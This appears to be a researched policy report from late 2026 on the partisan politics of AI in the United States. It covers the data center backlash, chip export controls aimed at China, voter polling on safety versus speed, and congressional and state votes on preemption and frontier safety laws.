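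Both candidates for governor of Wisconsin turned against data centers after speaking in favor of them. In January Tom Tiffany, a Republican congressman and Trump ally, praised data centers as "exciting new technology" and voted to speed up their construction. By May he was promising to repeal the state tax breaks that attract them, and he later tied the issue to the wind and solar projects he had opposed for years (Baram, *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash*, 2026). Tiffany's ads attacked "data center David Crowley", the Democratic nominee, who had once suggested that Wisconsin could become a global hub (Kertscher, *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?*, 2026). Crowley was also running on a platform friendly to the building trades, which made it harder for him to take a harder line than Tiffany (van Wagtendonk, *Amid Data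 Center Attack Ads, Crowley Balances Union Support, Public Opinion*, 2026). Neither candidate supported a moratorium (Spears, *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*, 2026).

New York went furthest. In July its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order creating the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve the biggest technology companies (Arevalo, *Texas governor pauses new data center development pending audits*).

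National Republicans had no common answer on data centers. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads that called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", although Husted also cosponsored the PREPARE Act on AI and jobs. The Republican Senate campaign committee warned AI companies that a Husted loss could weaken support for data centers nationwide. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary after calling for a federal ban on data centers. Axios reported that Trump persuaded Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their projects need.

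In Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio, candidates attacked whoever had helped bring in data centers, regardless of party, as happens with performance issues. A party might still come to own the issue if it kept opposing data centers after winning power, when it would have to answer for any loss of tax revenue and construction jobs.

### Why an electric bill is easier to campaign on

Brookings points out that residents can do little about the release of an AI product, which a company controls, but can fight a data center because it needs local permits. Zoning boards and utility commissions give them a place to fight, which Schattschneider thought many conflicts lack. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted data center moratoriums, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

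Voters also notice the costs of data centers in time for elections. Households see their electric bills every month, and a candidate can point to the tax break that an opponent signed. In November 2025, two Democrats unseated Republicans on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, after one of them complained of "sweetheart deals" for technology companies. Democrats who had criticized the industry's energy demands also won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey. Goldman (2025) notes in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that no exit polls showed whether voters had data centers in mind.

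A politician who prevents an AI catastrophe would have much less to show for it than one who restricts data centers. Nobody's electricity bill would fall, and voters could reasonably doubt that the danger had ever been real. Most governors also have no power over a model that a company trains in another state, but they can delay a data center in their own.

### Does the anger carry over to frontier AI?

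Some people hope that opposition to data centers will create a larger coalition for AI safety. Brookings calls them a "convenient proxy" for fears about lost jobs and lost control over technology. If that is right, a rural Republican who comes to a zoning meeting about water may later support tests for frontier AI. Companies also need large data centers to train the most capable models, so a long halt in construction would slow them down. Hawley has raised concerns about data centers, layoffs and loss of control, so at least one Republican senator sees the causes as compatible.

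But the demands are easy to separate. A company can pay for its own power, recycle its water and build behind a row of trees without changing how it tests a model. Shapiro's order and Abbott's audit deal with these local effects, and Trump's pledge deals only with power. Politicians who deliver these things can tell angry voters that they stood up to the AI industry, which gives them less reason to take on a harder fight over frontier models. The narrow data center bill on the House schedule in September is a small example.

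The push for frontier AI rules that month grew out of warnings from AI researchers, which gave Hawley and Blumenthal an opening to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A year of protests over data centers had not produced a similar opening.

The Annenberg surveys come closest to separating opposition to data centers from support for regulating AI. Republican opposition to nearby data centers rose much more than Republican support for regulation. If anger about data centers quickly increased support for regulation, the two should have risen together. The comparison is rough, because most Republicans already wanted more regulation and the question did not mention frontier models. A better test would measure whether people who oppose data centers are more likely than their neighbors to support mandatory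 safety testing, after accounting for party and general distrust of technology companies. None of these polls reports that comparison.

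## Which party claims competition with China?

As of December 2026, neither party clearly owned competition with China as an AI issue. President Trump tells people who want to slow AI down, whether they fear losing their jobs or losing control of AI, that China would take the lead. That is an argument for having few rules. But many of the politicians most worried about China want more control over American companies, because those companies sell the chips and models that Chinese developers want. By December, Republican security hawks and Democrats in Congress were working together to restrict chip sales that the White House favored.

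### The case for building faster

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Under the plan, federal agencies are to remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving that state AI-related funding. Trump has said that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

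AI companies and their allies extend this argument to preemption. They say that if each state writes its own rules, a developer has to spend time and money complying with dozens of laws while its Chinese competitors keep working. A single, light national standard, they argue, would avoid that. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who argue that regulation could cost the country its lead.

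The argument works better against some safety rules than others. A long pause in training would give Chinese developers time to catch up unless they paused too. Publishing a safety plan takes a large company little time, so it is much harder to see how that would cause the United States to lose its lead.

The Action Plan also partly takes the opposite approach, recommending stricter enforcement of chip export controls and suggesting exploring ways to check where advanced chips are. In January 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, told House Republicans that a bill to limit chip sales would strengthen Trump's plan, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

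### The case for denying China chips

Companies train frontier AI on thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. According to Lawfare, both parties long agreed that keeping the best chips from China protected America's lead. The Trump administration broke with that consensus. Its theory is that selling chips earns billions for American companies and a 25 percent tariff for the Treasury, while refusing leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

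The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do without American chips. Supporters of sales argue that these sales keep China dependent on American technology, and that the permitted chips are not the most advanced. Opponents reply that China will develop its own chips anyway and will use American ones to catch up in AI in the meantime.

In early 2026 the administration planned to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The first licenses followed in May. But H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The administration kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market and tried to stop smugglers from moving them through third countries.

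Congress responded with three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the versions that congressional leaders had agreed on by December.

| Bill | What it would do | Leading sponsors | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Representative Mast and Senator Banks (Republicans) | 42–2, one member voting present |
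| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Senator Cotton (Republican) | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | Senators Ricketts and Risch (Republicans), Schumer and Kim (Democrats) | Approved |

The Chip Security Act depends on knowing where a chip is. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) favors locating chips by timing their replies, a method developers have demonstrated on Nvidia chips. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than about 500 kilometers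 away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since the network itself may be slow.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without buying a chip, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

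If the official is right, chip controls alone won't preserve the American lead. AI companies would also have to check more carefully who uses their models. The accusation came from agencies in Trump's government, so the White House seems closer to the security hawks on copied models than on chips.

### Republican hawks against the White House

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act by saying "America must win the AI arms race." Mast shares Trump's premise but wants Congress to review chip sales as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. The committee lists several Republican committee and subcommittee chairs as cosponsors. Roll Call (2026) reported that only two members voted no when the committee approved the bill in January 2026, despite opposition from Sacks in the White House.

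The Chip Security Act had 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers in the House, according to Legis1. It gained urgency in March, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

In October 2025 the Senate easily approved the GAIN AI Act, a measure to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China*, 2025). Senator Jim Banks led the effort. The measure was an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final bill left it out despite the Senate vote.

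Banks tried again in 2026 with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who agrees with him on little else. By July they had all three bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Banks's office. Their concessions included shortening the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Democratic senators supported chip controls, but they then voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. That vote also delayed the chip measures.

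When the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Democrats attacked Trump as too soft on China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while President Biden let critical technology leave the country. The Biden administration had also allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China.

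Industry groups lobbied hard against the bills, though Anthropic did not join them. One group, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that chip tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Some conservatives agreed with the industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out provisions that would harm American chipmakers.

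Nvidia's position weakened in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the job over a relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during this absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about a return. Republican senators were much less friendly at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, where Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang had been arrogant, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee authorized a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he refused to testify.

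Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs that committee, approved adding the three bills to the defense package the same day. His was the last approval they needed. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain. But on December 7, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the bills. The GAIN AI Act's fate is a reason to wait for the final text.

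### When pollsters force a choice

In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage its risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most Republicans still chose careful development.

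Change Research, a polling firm, asked voters about possible drawbacks of strict AI rules, whereas the Fox question did not mention that care might mean falling behind. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in the firm's March 2025 survey, 62 percent wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", while 20 percent preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risks. In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would support stricter rules that might mean giving up the lead to China, and a majority said they would. Republicans were less willing than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the party gap is unclear.

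These voters did care about competition with China. In the 2025 survey, 65 percent of respondents, including 80 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats, thought preserving the American lead in AI was a worthwhile goal. Many people want both the lead and the rules, so making them choose shows only which one they would give up first.

Pollsters can also present the foreign threat as a reason either to restrict AI or to develop it faster. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, presented it as a reason for restriction in June 2026, when it asked 1,023 likely voters whether policy should put keeping AI "away from America's enemies" ahead of innovation (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026).

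| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | All voters (%) | Democrats choosing caution (%) | Republicans choosing caution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, via Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Speed to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80–20 | – | – |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | 76–12 | 80 | 73 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies | Innovation and faster development | 67–21 | 66 | 69 |
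| AIPI, June 2026 | Restrict technology sales for national security | Help American companies sell more | 64–25 | 64 | 66 |

Democrats were seven points more cautious than Republicans when the question mentioned no foreign country. In AIPI's questions, Republicans were slightly more cautious, though the differences are well within sampling error. Wanting to beat China can lead a Republican to favor speed in one poll and restriction in another.

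Question wording affected the size of the majority more than which side held it. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. Support for limits weakened when the survey mentioned that China might take the lead, but even then only a minority wanted rapid development.

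Polls on chip sales give similar results. AIPI told voters the purpose of each of the three bills but gave no counterarguments, and between 60 and 66 percent supported each one. A survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, taken just after the midterms, found 57 percent in favor of strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent against. American Compass is a conservative think tank that wants to ban these sales. The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) gave voters arguments for both sides, and 58 percent chose to ban all AI chip sales to China, including 67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats.

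### Whose issue is it?

Republican voters care more than Democratic voters about the AI race. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In YouGov's survey for American Compass, 49 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats considered winning very important, and another 35 percent of Democrats said AI "is not a race". Republican candidates also discussed beating China more often on their websites in 2026. If voters associate either party with this issue, it is probably the Republicans.

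It is harder to tell which party voters trust, because none of these polls asked which would better handle AI competition with China. The nearest questions don't favor Republicans much. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, the parties tied at 37 percent on tariffs and trade. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that independents sided with Democrats on international conflicts, although anger over the Iran war may explain that better than views on China. Republicans' old advantage on defense has not obviously carried over to AI.

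Egan's work suggests looking at what a party does in office. The Republican record is divided, because the president allowed sales that Republican committee chairs tried to restrict. Democratic leaders were more united on chips, but their voters were less interested in winning a race, so the party would struggle to make competition with China a signature issue. Both parties' voters want to deny China the best chips, which makes that goal close to a valence issue. Whether to sell older chips and whether to regulate American developers are position issues, and Republicans are divided on both.

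### The race as an argument for safety rules

A larger lead over China leaves more room for caution at home. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and a testing law delays the release of each new American model by one month. If testing doesn't slow the work on the next model, the American lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. A pause, however, would keep shrinking the lead for as long as it lasted. Chip controls that keep China further behind therefore make a testing law easier to defend, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for both.

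Fear of China can also support safety testing. In the American Compass survey, people who wanted to ban all chip sales chose among three arguments. Forty-four percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and only 17 percent chose the one about a race. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found in May that 83 percent of 750 Republican voters were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals would exploit advanced AI. Seventy-seven percent supported a plan Trump was then considering, under which the government would test advanced systems for national security risks before release. The question named Trump, so some of that support may have been loyalty to him.

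A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would be much the same whether its sponsor feared China or an accident at an American company. A test for loss of control is harder to justify by pointing to a foreign enemy, because the danger would come from the American model itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers both kinds of danger, which may be why Hawley can present it as a security measure.

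The three chip bills don't regulate how American companies test their own models, so a senator could vote for all of them and still oppose every domestic safety rule. Safety groups that support the bills as a way to keep America ahead in AI also risk having opponents use that goal against a later testing law. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act partly because tracking chips would let American companies export more of them and keep American AI "dominant globally".

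## What do votes in Congress and the states show?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress was more divided than that vote suggests, and it still hadn't settled the dispute in December 2026. State legislatures offer better evidence, because some have voted on safety duties for the companies that build frontier AI. By mid-2026 three states governed by Democrats, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws that impose such duties. Nearly every Republican in the New York Senate voted for that state's bill, but no state governed by Republicans had passed a similar one.

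### How to read a legislative record

A roll call is a vote in which the clerk records each member's choice. The party difference measures how far a roll call divides the parties. It is the percentage of one party's members who vote yes minus the percentage of the other's. If 90 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans vote for a bill, the party difference is 60 percentage points.

Roll-call votes cover only what leaders allow onto the floor. The Speaker largely controls the schedule in the House and the majority leader largely controls it in the Senate, and neither has much reason to hold a vote that splits their own party. An issue can therefore divide Congress for years and produce few recorded votes.

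Roll-call votes can understate how much the parties differ, as they did on civil rights. The political scientist Eric Schickler compared four records of House members' actions on civil rights between 1933 and 1973: roll calls, speeches, bills they sponsored, and discharge petitions, which members sign to force a blocked bill out of committee. Few civil rights bills reached the floor, because senior southern Democrats dominated the committee that controlled access to it. On roll calls before the 1960s, northern Democrats were only slightly more likely than northern Republicans to support civil rights. But in the 1940s, northern Democrats were already much more likely than northern Republicans to sign the discharge petitions.

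In *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment*, Xiang and Shiraito (2025) combined all four records in one statistical model. They too found a gradual change, which sped up around the 1948 election and during the civil rights movement. Ordinary members from the North had begun to move long before 1964, which complicates Carmines and Stimson's account that national leaders divided first. Anyone who waits for a party-line roll call on AI safety could likewise notice the split years late.

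Sponsorship avoids this problem, because any member can introduce a bill or cosponsor a colleague's without the leaders' permission. But cosponsoring takes little effort, and its meaning depends on how many members sign. Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026), in *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, compared the party mix of each bill's supporters from 1973 to 2025 with a random draw from the chamber. On their scale, zero means a random mix and higher numbers mean more Democrats than a random draw would give. House bills sponsored by Democrats scored 0.13 when two to four members supported them, and up to 0.84 when a few dozen did. As Congress polarized, mid-size groups lost much of their share of members from the other party, but small groups kept theirs.

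A bill with one Republican and one Democratic sponsor, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's, is weak evidence that the parties agree, because such pairs are common even in a polarized Congress. A bill with thirty or forty supporters split about evenly between the parties would be much more unusual.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

The moratorium began in the House, in the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's tax and immigration program. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). The House passed the bill 215–214 in May 2025. Republicans voted 215–2 in favor, with one voting present, and all 212 Democrats who voted were against (House Republican Cloakroom, *Wednesday May 21st 2025*, 2025). The party difference was 99 points (215/217 − 0/212).

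That party difference has little to do with AI. In July the House voted on the Senate's version, which no longer contained the moratorium, and every Democrat and two Republicans again voted no. The difference was still 99 points. Members were voting on taxes and Trump's program as a whole, and the moratorium was one part of the earlier version.

In the Senate, the special process for budget bills excludes provisions that mainly concern other policies. Ted Cruz, who led the effort there, therefore rewrote the moratorium to require states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of new federal broadband funds. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a "rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans against the plan. Its opponents also included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State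 AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the plan would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. During an all-night session on the budget, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined two Democrats and another Republican in proposing to remove the moratorium.

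The Senate adopted their amendment at 4:24 in the morning on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it, according to Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Other votes that night split exactly along party lines at 47–53, which gives the size of each side (the 47 include independents who sit with the Democrats). The party difference on the moratorium was therefore

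47/47 − 52/53 = 1.000 − 0.981 = 0.019, or about 2 points.

Thirteen minutes later the same senators rejected an amendment on wind and solar power by a party-line vote, a difference of 100 points.

But the 2 points overstate how much the senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had written, as Andrews noted in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Cruz had an obvious interest in making the defeat look like bad luck, but his claim is plausible. A majority may have been ready to accept a five-year moratorium only hours before 99 senators voted to have none. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters were going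 to lose, and voting to keep the moratorium would only have put them on record against 17 governors of their own party or their own state's officials.

Senators could also vote yes for different reasons. Some opposed any limit on state AI laws. Others wanted more exemptions, or national rules from Congress before it overrode the states' rules. Blackburn evidently did not oppose preemption in principle, since in March 2026 the senator released a draft law that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

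The vote is good evidence that a blanket moratorium with nothing in its place had become too unpopular to defend, but it gives little evidence of agreement on what the rules should be or who should write them.

### Preemption by other means

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace fifty state regimes, and Cruz told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks (*Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the idea controversial and hoped for a version that "preserves states' rights". Lawmakers were wary of blocking state laws without a national framework because they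 feared that deepfakes and AI scams would spread unchecked (Washington Examiner, *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*).

On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on the subject. There was a roll call on the first, but this time negotiators kept the language out of the bill without one, so nobody can count how many Republicans opposed it.

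Republican voters' opinions on preemption were not very firm in a late November poll, which suggests why Republican leaders might not have feared their voters much either way. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), Republicans first said by 47 to 41 percent that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. A later question described the dispute over the defense bill as one between the parties and gave each side's argument, and Republicans then took their own party's side by 44 to 32 percent. Demand Progress opposes preemption, and the second question added arguments as well as party names, so the change isn't a clean measure of how much party cues matter.

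Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to create a litigation team solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, much as under Cruz's plan. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue and can try to attach conditions to grants, but an executive order does not repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made that objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

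In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comment on its proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

By then Colorado had already weakened its AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026 the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a milder replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but companies had also been pressing the state to scale the law back. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists political pressure alongside executive orders and preemption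 as ways the administration has tried to stop state AI laws.

### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the plan as broad preemption combined with light regulation by existing agencies. EPIC objected that the plan offered little protection and heavily promoted dangerous systems. The next major bill had three sponsors from each party, even though these proposals had made preemption look like a Republican cause.

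On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would impose safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models.

The duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it judges and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. It also calls for outside audits, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the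 frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Safety groups supported much of this but opposed preempting state laws in return. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought the duties were too weak to justify what states would give up. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA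 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

State legislators of both parties objected too. On June 16 more than 200 of them wrote to Congress demanding that it drop preemption, arguing that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI advanced quickly. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signers. About 54 percent of state legislators were Republicans when Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them, so Republicans were only slightly underrepresented. Like a discharge petition, the letter shows where legislators stand without a floor vote. On this question, Republican state legislators are often closer to their Democratic colleagues than to a Republican president.

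Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Like the draft, it relies on licensed independent evaluators, and it would have them assess large developers every six months. Its preemption of state law is narrower than the draft's. States could not place new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for businesses that use AI.

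After Democrats won the House, Trahan went further in a November 19 outline, calling for "floor preemption", under which a state law that protects people more than the federal one would survive. That would meet Carson's main objection and remove most of what AI companies hoped to gain from a national standard. Voters divide by party more on this choice than on regulation in general. In the Demand Progress poll, Democrats preferred, by 61 to 24 percent, a federal minimum that states could exceed, while Republicans preferred a single standard by 46 to 38 percent.

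None of these bills had reached the floor when the September warnings about AI arrived. Cruz said his committee was working on a possible session to amend and vote on AI bills, but told Roll Call that "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. Leaders usually avoid a vote when both parties are internally divided, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found wide disagreement within each, although Democrats generally favored heavier regulation.

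Even a roll call on the FRONTIER Act would be hard to interpret, because members would be voting on safety duties and preemption together. A progressive Democrat might vote no because the duties were too weak, and a conservative Republican because they were too strong. If equal shares of each party voted no, the roll call would show no difference between the parties, despite their opposite reasons.

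### Safety duties in the states

State votes are easier to interpret because a state bill can impose duties without overriding another government's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the duties in New York and California, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois and Ohio measures. In every state below, one party controlled both the legislature and the governorship.

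| Measure | What it requires of frontier developers | Party in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits | Democratic | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | Democratic | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Democratic | Takes effect January 2027 |
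| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk, starting in 2028 | Democratic | Became law in July 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Nothing specific to frontier models; bans AI built to encourage self-harm or crime, among other uses | Republican | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah SB 149 (2024) | Nothing specific to frontier models; some businesses must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI | Republican | In force |
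| Ohio HB 628 (introduced 2025) | Nothing mandatory; a voluntary license for independent evaluators | Republican | Proposed |

When a vote total is not broken down by party, the number of seats each party held still limits how far apart the parties could have been. In the New York Senate, for example, the RAISE Act passed 58–1, with four senators not voting, when Democrats held 41 seats and Republicans 22. The gap would be largest if the one opponent and all four nonvoters were Republicans. In that case, 17 of the 18 Republicans who voted (94 percent) would have supported the bill, compared with all 41 Democrats, a gap of 6 points. The other limits below use the same method.

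| Vote | Yes–no | Party difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US House, budget bill with the moratorium, May 2025 | 215–214 | 99 |
| US Senate, removing the moratorium, July 2025 | 99–1 | 2 |
| California Senate, SB 1047, August 2024 | 30–9 | 100 at most |
| California Senate, SB 53, September 2025 | 29–8 | 100 at most |
| New York Senate, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58–1 | 6 at most |
| New York Assembly, RAISE Act, June 2025 | 119–22 | 58 at most |
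| Texas House, HB 149, April 2025 | 146–3 | 5 at most |
| Texas Senate, HB 149, May 2025 | 31–0 | 0 |

The California limits are too loose to be much use on their own. But Republicans held only nine or ten of the state's 40 Senate seats at the time, and the two bills drew nine and eight votes against, about what a party-line vote would produce. In New York, by contrast, Republicans cannot have voted as a bloc in either chamber. Even if every Democrat in the Assembly supported the RAISE Act, at least 16 Republicans did too.

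The version of the bill that New York's Republicans voted on was stricter than SB 53, because it would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated a milder version before signing it that December. Republicans were a small minority in both chambers and could not have stopped the bill, so they gave up little by voting yes. They also never had to decide whether to put such a bill on the agenda.

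Republicans who control a state do have to decide that, and so far they have chosen other AI rules. In Texas, they passed HB 149 with the support of nearly every Democrat in the legislature, but the law mostly bans harmful purposes and does not require developers to find out what their most capable models might do by accident. The clearest case of a Republican legislator trying to enact frontier safety duties in a Republican state is in Utah, where Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans. The main recorded opposition came from his own party in Washington. The White House told Utah lawmakers that it opposed the bill, which did not become law.

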